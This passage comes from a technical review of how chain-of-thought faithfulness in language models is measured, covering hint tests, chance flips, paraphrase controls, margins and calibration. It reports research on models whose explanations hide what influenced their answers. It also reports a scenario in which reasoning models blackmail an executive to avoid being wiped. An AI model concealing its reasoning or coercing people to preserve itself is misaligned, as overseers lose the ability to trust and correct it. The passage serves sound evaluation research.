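| CT faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| phi-CCT | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| F-AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

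The model treats influential and irrelevant edits in the same way throughout. Adding ten real flips raises its phi-CCT and leaves its F-AUROC unchanged, but adding ten chance flips lowers every score, because it puts edits in the influential group that there was no reason to mention in the explanations.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Siegel and colleagues used these metrics in one of the broadest studies of faithfulness so far, covering 75 models (34 pretrained and 41 instruction-tuned) from 13 families, most of them from 2024. The smallest model with public weights had 500 million parameters, and seven models were available only through their companies' interfaces. For each of three datasets, they made 20,000 edits by inserting random adjectives and adverbs and keeping the 5% that sounded most natural. They used greedy decoding to avoid chance changes.

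Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the metrics rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC had the strongest rank correlation with it. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models reason less faithfully, but they tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning. F-AUROC tests whether the explanation reports what influenced the answer, so the two findings are compatible.

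Some of the trend could come from indecisiveness. If smaller models have more near ties, more of their flips will be noise, and the last column of the table shows the effect on their scores. Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness of sampling, but an irrelevant word can still tip a near tie. However, the CCT gives such flips little weight, and its scores also rose with accuracy, so chance flips are unlikely to explain the whole trend. Repeating the analysis on answers with large margins would show how much of the trend remains.

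Siegel and colleagues raised a different doubt about their own result. On simple commonsense tasks, the explanation people find most plausible often also describes the best way to solve the problem. A capable model trained to write plausible explanations could score well without accurately reporting how it reached its answer. They warned that the trend may not hold where a model has an incentive to hide how it decided.

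### Hints and lucky guesses

In a hint test, the model usually answers a multiple-choice question without help, then answers it again with a hint that favours another option. The usual score, defined in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), is the share of switches to the hinted option for which the explanation names the hint as a reason. It resembles the CT, except that it ignores switches to any other option. This excludes many chance flips, but a guessing model will still sometimes pick the hinted option by chance.

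Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They considered only questions on which the model had not chosen the hinted option unaided. Let p be the share of these on which it switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options. Leaving out the model's first answer and the hinted option, there are n − 2 others. If chance switches land evenly, each option receives q / (n − 2) of them, including the hinted one. The share of switches to the hinted option that chance does not explain is then

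α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

and the corrected score is the raw score divided by α, with a maximum of 1. Suppose that a model switches to the hinted option on 30% of four-option questions and to one of the other two on 12%. Chance accounts for 6 of the 30 points, so α is 0.8, and a raw score of 40% becomes 50%. Using this method, Chen and colleagues reported scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

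The division is correct only if the model never mentions the hint when it reaches the hinted option by chance. If it sometimes mentions the hint in those cases and then dismisses it, the corrected score will be too high.

The assumption that chance flips land evenly across the other options matters more. It is harmless if the tester picks the hinted option at random from those the model didn't choose. The model may strongly prefer one of them, but that one is no more likely than the others to be hinted, so the errors average out. The assumption fails if the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong will often get it right on a second attempt.

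METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often a model's answers change by chance. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions wrong on a first attempt without a clue. When METR asked those 52 questions again, still without a clue, the model got 16 right. If the second prompt had included a clue to the correct answer, a tester would have attributed all 16 switches to the clue and recorded any explanation that did not mention it as unfaithful.

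The correction would remove only a small part of this distortion. Suppose a model always mentions a clue when it uses one. The clue changes its answer to the correct one on 30% of the questions it first got wrong. On another 30%, it reaches the correct answer without using or mentioning the clue, and it switches to each of the two other options on 10%. The raw score is 50%. The correction assumes that the chance rate for the correct answer is also 10%, which gives an α of 0.83 and a corrected score of 60%, well below the true figure of 100%.

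### How much silence can chance explain?

*Lie to Me* counts every switch to the hinted option without correcting for chance, but one of its hints allows a rough estimate of the chance rate. Five of the six hints added text to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The sixth only moved the hinted option to position (A), and models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%). Chance switches should occur at about the same rate whatever the hint, so 3.1% is a rough ceiling on their average rate, unless moving an option to (A) made models avoid it. With the five text hints, models switched in 34% of runs.

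Subtracting 186 silent switches from each hint's total, as possible chance cases, changes the acknowledgement rate most for hints that produced few switches. The hint that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation produced only 650 switches, and its rate rises from 36% to 50%. The hint about unauthorised access to the answers produced 3,232 switches, and its rate rises only from 79% to 84%. Part of the apparent difference between hints may therefore be noise.

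The differences between models are too large for chance flips to explain. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 40% of the hints that changed its answer, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For chance to account for the gap, Seed would have had to reach the hinted option by luck on about 12% of its runs, four times the estimated average.

The results also qualify the earlier finding that model size hardly predicts acknowledgement, because accuracy predicts it well. Across the twelve models, accuracy without hints and acknowledgement rate have a Spearman correlation of 0.76. This agrees with Siegel and colleagues' result, although less accurate models probably also have more chance switches. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that classifiers disagree when judging mentions, so the acknowledgement rates depend on which classifier is used.

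A tester can avoid most lucky guesses by removing the answer options. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unspoken Hints*, partly because they regarded the options as a partial hint. They gave GPT-4o 100 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers. It solved 18% of them unaided and 71% when the prompt included the correct answer, labelled as restricted data. Chance flips can't explain this gain, because they would lose correct answers about as often as they gained them. Only 3% of the model's responses acknowledged the hint. Even if the hint had improved every one of those responses, its effect went unacknowledged in more than nine tenths of the gain. *CRoS* (2026) also uses open-ended questions and takes two further precautions. It uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, and its hints always suggest a wrong answer.

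### Clues that the model reliably uses

METR also replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, using 199 difficult maths problems with whole-number answers. It discarded any problem that the model solved at least once in ten attempts without a clue. This filter is good but not perfect, since a problem that the model can solve 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting through.

By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. A tester who kept only the runs in which it used them would have a small and possibly unusual sample. For example, the model might use a clue more often when it can interpret the clue immediately and so has less need to write about it. METR therefore wrote a prompt that strongly encouraged the model to use the clues, and kept only the clues it used in at least 95% of runs. For Qwen3-235B, which used the clues less consistently,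 METR set the threshold at 60% to 70%.

METR then measured how well each model understood a clue without a CoT. It showed the model 100 variations of the clue, each pointing to a different number, and required an immediate answer to each. The share of correct answers is the model's no-CoT credence in the clue. A credence of 99% or more means the clue is trivial for the model, and 1% or less means the model needs its CoT to decipher it. A model that can't answer immediately for other reasons, as might be true of the distilled models discussed earlier, would also get a low credence. To reduce this risk, METR chose three models trained to answer both with and without extended reasoning.

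All the clues METR replicated from earlier hint tests were trivial for all three models. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a CoT, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. Checking for these steps matters because a clue can act through reasoning that never names it, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues. When METR required an explicit mention, the models often failed even on complex clues.

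The high usage rate has a drawback. METR's prompt presented the maths problem as unsolvable and the clue as a solvable problem, which METR acknowledged may have made the models more likely to write about the clue. The test did not eliminate chance completely either. METR manually checked the runs with a credence below 0.7 that its automated judge had labelled unfaithful. It confirmed nine as unfaithful, but in two of those the model may simply have solved the original problem.

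## How can noise and confidence be controlled for?

To account for chance flips, a tester can measure how many answers would have changed anyway, using control edits or repeated sampling. The tester can also hold confidence constant, either by comparing only answers the models were about equally sure of or by using a measure that confidence doesn't affect.

### Paraphrases as a baseline

Every targeted edit also changes the wording, which Yang and colleagues treat as a problem of causal inference. If a tester changes a patient in a medical question from male to female and the model's answer changes, attributing the new answer to gender assumes that the choice of words made no difference. This assumption, called treatment variation irrelevance, does not hold for language models.

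They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase of matching size. They measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changed, then give another language model up to 50 attempts to reword the original prompt so that the share changed is within half a percentage point of that. The sizes need to match because larger paraphrases can flip more answers. Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases went from changing 5% of the patient's description to changing 60%.

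Their opening example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, excluding questions where gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The matched paraphrases changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a 70-billion-parameter distilled version, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a statistically significant difference. The smaller model changed its answers twice as often when gender was swapped, but there was weaker evidence that gender itself had any effect.

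They then reanalysed MedPerturb, which had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about treatment, and four edits, which swap the patient's gender, remove it, add expressions of uncertainty, or add colourful language. With two Llama models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

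The matching was much worse for the style edits, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. Among edits that changed over 20% of tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest all changed too little. Comparing a targeted edit with a smaller paraphrase makes the edit look more influential than it is, so the mismatch can't explain the null results, but it somewhat weakens the five positive ones. The problem was clear when Yang and colleagues used an even smaller baseline, a single added sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Both kinds of style edit then appeared to have large effects.

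### Resampling is a weaker control

The easiest baseline is to ask the same question again, as METR did with the questions Claude had got wrong. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Llama model changed its wrong answers to some problems after seeing a hint, but it also solved 59% of those problems on a fresh attempt without the hint.

However, resampling measures only the randomness of the model's output, and an edit also changes the input. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original and edited MedPerturb prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers differed by more than resampling would produce. Twelve of those 14 effects did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures. The paraphrase test uses different statistics and is stricter, which may explain part of this drop.

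One of their results shows that comparing models by statistical significance can mislead. On the question about managing at home, swapping gender moved the answers of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models by almost exactly the same amount. The effect was significant only in the larger model, because its repeated answers varied less than half as much. Counting significant effects would wrongly make the larger model look more sensitive to gender.

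### Effects that the baseline can hide

The paraphrase test can detect a strong effect. When Yang and colleagues asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far above the baseline. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers to the same question, as it should.

A targeted edit can have an effect even if it doesn't beat the baseline. Suppose that a paraphrase typically moves a model's log-odds by 1 unit in a random direction, and that the change in meaning from a gender swap moves them by another 0.5, up on some questions and down on others. If the two movements are independent, the typical total is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. If flips rise in proportion, a flip rate of 14.1% becomes about 15.8%. The p-value reported for MedQA implies a standard error of about 1.3 points on the difference,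 so the test would usually miss an effect of this size. Yang and colleagues accordingly interpret their null results as failures to distinguish an edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that gender has no effect.

An effect that is always in the same direction is much easier to detect, because the random variation averages out. In their test on Bias-in-Bios, a set of professional biographies, for example, they asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Changing the words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, an effect far too consistent to be chance. But in the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

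The two figures are consistent. The models' log-odds on these questions had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few biographies were near a tie. If the log-odds followed a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 17, a shift of half a unit would change the sign of only about 1.2% of them.

The direction of the shifts may also matter for another null result. Yang and colleagues repeated an audit of discrimination in 70 decision scenarios, such as whether to approve an application. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the 70-billion-parameter model's log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00, but the tests did not find that this or any of the other 13 demographic changes shifted the answers more than paraphrasing did. The tests compared only the size of the shifts, not their direction. If the paraphrases moved the answers up about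 as often as down, an average shift of 1.00 would still be evidence of bias. Comparing the average signed shifts would help settle the question.

### Why a divergence detects more than a flip rate

A flip rate misses any change that doesn't alter the chosen answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence between the answer distributions before and after each edit, then testing whether it is larger for the targeted edit than for the paraphrase of the same question. They prefer Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

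The measures were compared by adding random shifts of known size to the Llama models' real log-odds. In some conditions, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. When a model answered "yes" to 99 of 100 questions, the divergence still worked in the smaller model, while measures based on tables of yes and no answers failed completely.

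This makes divergence better for detecting an effect, but like other measures based on probabilities, it doesn't make two models comparable. In the same simulation, shifts in log-odds had to be larger in the more confident 70-billion-parameter model for divergence to detect them equally often.

### A fair control edit to reasoning

All of these experiments edited the prompt. Editing a chain of thought needs more care, because a paraphrase can easily be a bigger disturbance than the error it is meant to control for. Resck and colleagues found that paraphrases changed more answers than inserted mistakes did. However, between 49% and 67% of the mistakes, depending on the language, were a single substitution, which changes less text than rewording even one whole sentence.

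A good control changes about as many tokens as the targeted edit, at the same point in the chain, without changing what the step implies. There are two such possible controls for the Huhulian question.

| Version of the step | Purpose | Answer it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 24% of those people have at least four televisions | Original | 7.2% |
| 24% of all people have at least four televisions | Targeted edit | 24% |
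| 24% of these people have at least four televisions | Paraphrase control | 7.2% |
| 24% of those people have at least four radios | Irrelevant-error control | 7.2% |

The version with radios is included because a false statement is odd text, and a model may react to the oddness. A paraphrase can't control for that, but an error that doesn't affect the arithmetic can. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) applies the same idea to the premises of logic puzzles about paths through a network. It compares edits that preserve the answer with similar edits that change it, on the same 345 examples. At the last checkpoint tested, the model was right on 97% of the puzzles whose answer stayed the same and 21% of those whose answer changed. Editing alone clearly did not cause the errors. The paper notes, though, that the model could have solved the puzzles whose answer stayed the same by ignoring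 the edit.

The same editor should produce every version, since editors leave traces in what they edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has the image editor that makes the targeted changes also reproduce some pictures with their content intact. For text, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) provides a usable instruction for a language model to paraphrase only the step about halfway through a chain and return the rest unaltered.

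Perturbation tests should account for sentences that state the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that corrupting the end of a chain had 19 times less effect once the researchers removed the sentence stating the answer. If a targeted edit alters that sentence but the control edit does not, the comparison mostly measures whether the model copies the last answer it reads.

With these controls, the method of Yang and colleagues could work for chains of thought as follows:

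1. Sample a chain for each question and choose a step by a fixed rule, such as the one halfway through.
2. Have one editor write the targeted edit, a paraphrase and an irrelevant error, matching the number of tokens changed.
3. Discard everything after the step, and sample the same number of continuations from the original and each edited version.
4. For each question, record how often each version leads to the answer that the targeted edit implies, and how far the whole distribution of answers moves.
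5. Subtract the control's result from the targeted edit's result question by question, and base the uncertainty on the number of questions, not the number of continuations.
6. Report the results for the unedited chain and both controls alongside the difference.

Suppose this produces the following results for the two imaginary models from the beginning.

| Share of continuations that answer 24% | Model X | Model Y |
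|---|---|---|
| Original step | 5% | 40% |
| Paraphrase control | 5% | 42% |
| Irrelevant-error control | 7% | 44% |
| Targeted edit | 90% | 47% |

If the tester compared one original answer with one answer after the targeted edit, the two would differ 86% of the time for Model X and 49% of the time for Model Y. Model Y would seem to depend on the step more than half as much as Model X does. But when the irrelevant error is used as the baseline, the step's content moves Model X by 83 points and Model Y by 3.

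A tester cannot detect a 3-point difference on a single question, because with 20 continuations per version, each of Model Y's percentages has a standard error of about 11 points. Averaging over 200 similar questions reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1.1 points. Equal numbers of continuations are especially important for divergences. Two small samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, so their measured divergence is above zero on average, and it is usually higher for an unsure model.

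### A control for truncation

Truncation removes text, so a paraphrase can't serve as its control. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tried neutral filler instead. They had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length changed 40.3%.

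They concluded that truncation overstates dependence, because disrupting the format of the reasoning is enough to push the model towards its default. When Qwen3-8B had to decide without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and nearly all the decisions that changed in the experiment shifted towards speaking. They attributed the 12.6-point gap between filler and truncation to the content in the half they had kept.

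The gap is good evidence that this content matters, but it doesn't show how much of the 27.7% came from the format. Filler removes the reasoning's content and disrupts its format, so a model that depended only on the content would also change more decisions under filler. A better control for the format would keep all the reasoning up to the point where it states a decision, then interrupt it in the same way.

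Mendi and Bent also found noise that adding more questions can't reduce. They trained the model three times with the same reward for correct decisions, changing only the random seed, and the gap was 4.6, 11.0 and −7.0 points. Testing whether a training method makes models depend more on their reasoning therefore requires several trained models as well as a large test set.

### Edits the model might have written itself

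A matched control doesn't help if the model disregards the targeted edit because it is unlike anything the model would write. Jia and Mu acknowledged that their inserted assertions of a wrong answer were unlike anything a model writes spontaneously. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, reasoning models decide to blackmail him.

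Researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at five influential points in each chain of reasoning. Some sentences were written by hand, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the remaining insertions, the researchers had the model continue repeatedly from the chosen point and kept sentences with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences are on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them there. They often reduced blackmail substantially, sometimes eliminating it, while the effects of the other insertions clustered near zero.

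How often the model ignored foreign text depended on the task. In the blackmail scenario, it carried on as if nothing had happened after 24.5% of the hand-written sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones, though it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7% and 67.4%. In maths problems, it ignored 9.2% of the hand-written sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggested that corrections in maths depend less on context. Relevance could explain part of the difference in the blackmail scenario, because a typical resampled sentence called the plan under discussion speculative, whereas a hand-written one just said that the model wasn't sure about this.

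If a model ignores a hand-written error in a faithfulness test, that is only weak evidence that its answer doesn't depend on its reasoning, because it might have followed an error of its own. Resampling until the model makes the error itself is often impractical, because a mistake that appears in one of every 10,000 continuations takes much longer to find than one that appears in one of every ten. A tester who used only resampled errors would mostly be testing questions on which the model was already unsure.

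Resampling is more useful for making controls. The tester can let the model rewrite a correct step many times and keep the versions that state the same result. These harmless rewordings are in the model's own style, so they avoid the problem of paraphrases that remove a reasoning model's habitual doubts.

Macar and colleagues also dealt with deleted steps that come back, by resampling until a sentence's content stopped reappearing and measuring its effect only in continuations where it never returned. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds on average and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. The method is less reliable for steps that the model nearly always writes again. If a capable model never multiplies the two percentages in a continuation, it has probably gone wrong in some other way too.

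### Grouping questions by margin

The controls so far don't make an indecisive model comparable with a decisive one, because subtracting a control rate doesn't remove the effect of the margin. Measuring the perturbation's effect in log-odds helps, especially for confident models. Mendi and Bent found that Qwen3-8B gave its decision a probability near 1 whether its reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing, so a score based on probabilities was always zero.

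Log-odds are hard to measure when the model writes a new continuation after each edit, because the tester sees only a sample of final answers. If 20 continuations all agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%, so the log-odds margin could be anything above about 1.8. That range includes both fairly sure and almost certain answers.

A tester who has only flip rates can instead compare models on questions with similar margins. In the earlier example, a false step flips 69% of answers with a margin of 0.5 and 2% of answers with a margin of 3. If 80% of one model's questions have the small margin and 20% of another's do, their overall flip rates are 56% and 16%, even though both models flip at the same rate on questions with the same margin.

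Resck and colleagues made a similar adjustment using the probability of the final answer. They divided all their results into ten equal groups by the logarithm of that probability and subtracted each group's average score before comparing languages. This works however confidence and the score are related. But the choice of margin matters, because the model gives its final answer after reasoning, and the reasoning may be what made it confident. If a model goes from undecided to 99% sure by working through a problem, adjusting for the 99% can remove part of the effect under study.

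The margin of the no-CoT answer avoids this, since the reasoning cannot have affected it. It is most informative as a signed value, for which the tester takes the answer the model reaches with its CoT and measures the log-odds between that answer and its closest rival when the model must respond without reasoning. A large positive value means the model already favoured the answer, a value near zero means it was undecided, and a negative value means the reasoning overturned its first choice. Comparing two models within each of these groups then shows which one depends more on its reasoning when both start with similar margins.

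Two problems remain. If a model can't answer properly without writing first, as may be true of the distilled models discussed earlier, its no-CoT margin will reflect a default or a guess. Also, two models that are equally undecided at the start can be unequally confident after reasoning, which affects how easily a later edit flips their answers. The control edits offer a partial check. If control flip rates differ widely between models in the same group, the grouping has not made their answers equally fragile.

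### Why calibration does not equalise confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80%. A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by one number, T, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers.

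Calibration makes a stated confidence mean the same thing in two models, but it doesn't make them equally confident. Suppose one model gives all its answers a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, while another gives all its answers 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but with two possible answers, their margins are 0.4 and 2.9 in log-odds.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how easily an answer flips, either. Dividing the logits by T also divides the margin m, the push d from the edit's content, and the random disturbance s by T. In the earlier formula, the flip probability depends on (d − m) / s, so T cancels. The most likely answer also stays the same, so under greedy decoding the same edits flip the answer.

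Calibration can put shifts in different models' log-odds on a common scale. If one model is overconfident, a shift of 1 in its log-odds represents less evidence than the same shift in a calibrated model, and dividing by the temperature T corrects for this. The correction assumes that a temperature fitted on ordinary questions still applies after an edit, but a model could be well calibrated on its own reasoning and badly overconfident after reading someone else's.

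Researchers can instead choose T to make two models equally confident. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) does this as a control. It fits one temperature to the original model so that its average confidence matches the lower confidence of a version whose stored facts have been edited. If the original model at that temperature shows the same change in behaviour as the edited one, lower confidence is enough to explain the change.

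Such matching would mislead as a correction for dependence, though. The tester must divide by 6 to bring a margin of 3 down to 0.5, which also shrinks an edit's effect from 1 unit to 0.17. Two models with equal dependence would then appear to differ by a factor of six.

### Does normalising the logits solve the problem?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed a measure meant to allow comparisons between models. They corrupt one step of a correct chain, remove everything after it, and measure how far the margin of the correct answer falls. If M is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, they first compute

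LD = M / S

where S is the average spread of the model's logits across its whole vocabulary on intact chains. The score, called normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is then

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

A score of 50 means that the corruption halved the margin. A score above 100 means that a wrong answer overtook the correct one, and a negative score means that the corruption widened the margin in favor of the correct answer.

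Ye and colleagues present S as the step that makes different models comparable. But every term in the final ratio contains the same S, so it cancels:

NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

The score is therefore normalised only by dividing by the clean margin. This removes differences of unit, since multiplying a model's logits by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but it doesn't remove the effect of confidence. If a false step lowers the margin by 1 in two models, a model with a clean margin of 0.5 scores 200 and one with a clean margin of 3 scores 33, so the indecisive model looks more dependent, as it does with flip rates.

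Dividing by the margin also magnifies noise. Ye and colleagues rejected scaling each question by the spread of its logits because this would inflate noise in low-confidence cases, but dividing by each question's clean margin has the same effect. They exclude only margins below one millionth, so if a margin of 0.01 falls to −0.5, the score for that question is 5,100.

They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA), and school maths (GSM8K). The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

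| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 0.6 (−0.2 to 2.1) | 8.0 (5.9 to 9.4) | 12.4 (9.8 to 14.6) |
| PrOntoQA | 20.6 (18.5 to 23.1) | 84.3 (82.0 to 85.7) | −52.5 (−58.0 to −46.5) |
| GSM8K | 96.7 (69.4 to 122.3) | 96.1 (72.2 to 118.7) | 61.5 (51.5 to 73.6) |

Another reason the bracket scores are uncertain is that the paper's summary table gives 3.0 for Llama and 9.5 for DeepSeek. The paper's text also swaps those two models' PrOntoQA scores, although its tables agree with each other.

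On GSM8K, the intervals for Llama and DeepSeek are about 50 points wide, so the average corruption could have removed three quarters of the margin or reversed it. Real differences between the problems or a few near-ties could produce intervals this wide. The GSM8K margins also use only the first token of each answer. In a model that splits numbers into digits, 18 and 16 begin with the same token, so the score can't distinguish them.

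The most striking result is Gemma's score of −52.5 on PrOntoQA. The model got 99% of the puzzles right, and corrupting its reasoning raised the margin of the correct answer by about half. Ye and colleagues called this anti-faithful and concluded that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalisation of an answer it had already computed. But if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, the score should be near zero. The negative score means that corrupting the reasoning had a large effect in an unexpected direction.

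The edits may explain the direction of the effect. A typical corruption changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the answer to each puzzle is true or false. If a negative statement makes Gemma more likely to answer "false", it will raise the margin wherever "false" is correct. Truncation could also explain the direction, because the score compares a corrupted chain that stops early with a complete intact one, and Gemma may have been more confident in its answer after a shorter chain.

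Ye and colleagues generated paraphrases as controls, but the formula doesn't use them. Cutting a paraphrased chain at the same step would show how much of each score comes from truncation. Scoring puzzles whose answer is true separately from those whose answer is false would test the explanation based on negation. Averaging the margins over all questions before dividing would keep a few near-ties from dominating the result. The score would still be a share of each model's own margin, so a model with small margins could score higher than an equally dependent one with large margins.

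## Can models of different capability be compared on equal terms?

Comparing answers with similar margins controls for indecision, but two models with equal margins can still differ in ability. After the same edit, one model may spot an error that the other misses, or finish a calculation that the other does not. Capability matching is meant to remove these differences by comparing models only on questions, tasks or training checkpoints where they perform equally well.

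### Questions that both models answer correctly

The most direct method is to keep only the questions that every model answered correctly, as von Recum and colleagues did with nine reasoning models. If a model then gets a question wrong after an edit, the edit seems to be the reason.

But as with the questions that Jia and Mu kept, some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of four-option questions right, and that it either knows an answer or guesses at random. It must know 20% of the answers. It guesses on the other 80% and gets a quarter of those right, which supplies the remaining 20%. So half of its correct answers are luck. For a model with accuracy a on questions with C options,

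share of answers known = (C × a − 1) / (C − 1)

share of correct answers that are luck = (1 − a) / (a × (C − 1))

Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explained the equivalent correction for school exams, which subtracts W / (C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices per question. On a 100-question exam with four choices per question, a student with 40 right and 60 wrong answers gets a corrected score of 20.

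Keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly barely helps. Suppose a second model gets 90% right and knows everything the first one knows. On average, the two models will both be right on 37.5 out of 100 questions.

| | Model with 40% accuracy | Model with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all its correct answers that are luck | 50% | 4% |
| Share of its correct answers on shared questions that are luck | 47% | 2% |
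| Shared questions it gets wrong if it guesses again | 35% | 2% |

The last row shows the results if an edit only made both models guess again. Even then, the weaker model would seem to depend far more on its reasoning.

Real models don't always either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible" for people taking exams. Partial knowledge can raise the share of correct answers that involve luck. If the first model can rule out one wrong option whenever it doesn't know the answer, it needs to know only 10% of the answers to score 40%, and three quarters of its correct answers involve luck. Confident mistakes lower the share, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer isn't guessing and so can't get lucky. Yu and colleagues found many such mistakes in their smallest model.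 One half is therefore a rough guide, and the true share could be higher or lower.

### Screening out lucky guesses

A tester can ask each question several times and keep only those that the model gets right repeatedly. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting a question right ten times in a row. The options need shuffling between attempts, or a model that always picks (A) will pass on every question where (A) is correct.

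A lenient threshold does little to filter out lucky guesses. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) kept four-option science questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A model guessing at random would pass that test on 26% of questions, slightly more than the 25% it would get right in a single attempt. Requiring four correct answers out of four would cut the 26% to 0.4%.

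Even so, when a hint encoded a wrong answer as a small calculation, filtering the questions roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that answer. Filtering hardly changed how often the model followed a hint that stated the answer outright. Dhoot and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the apparent hint-following had come from questions the model couldn't solve.

Von Recum and colleagues used maths problems with numerical answers, which are harder to guess. But the 20 most common answers made up 53% of the total, so a model could still have done well by guessing popular numbers. The team therefore kept at most 20 problems for each answer.

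Models could also be allowed to decline to answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests a scoring rule from education that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer among n options. A random guess therefore scores zero on average. Under this rule, the strongest GPT models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. A filter based on abstention would therefore depend on each model's tendency to abstain when uncertain, as well as on its knowledge.

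Strict filters also leave out the most interesting questions, which are those near the limit of a model's competence. Jia and Mu found that error-following rises as a model nears that limit, and a weak model is least likely to answer these questions correctly every time.

### Equally right, but not equally in need of reasoning

Two models may both reliably answer a question with a CoT even though only one of them needs it. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need as a model's accuracy with a CoT minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. They tested eleven models on five kinds of encoded hint. Almost every model could decode almost every hint with a CoT, so the models looked equally capable, but they differed greatly in how well they could decode the hints without one.

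On logic puzzles that involved eliminating options, for example, most models did well without a CoT. OLMo3-32B got 83% of the easiest puzzles right without one, but only 4% of the hardest. Most models needed a CoT to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Using one raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

The multiplication task asked only for the remainder after dividing the product by four, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. Opus may have used this shortcut, so its result does not show that it can multiply five-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Either way, a tester who assumed that long multiplication forces every model to write out its steps would have been wrong about Opus.

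Matching models on their accuracy with a CoT is therefore not enough. A fairer comparison would use questions that both models reliably answer correctly with a CoT and reliably fail without one.

### Equal accuracy on a whole task

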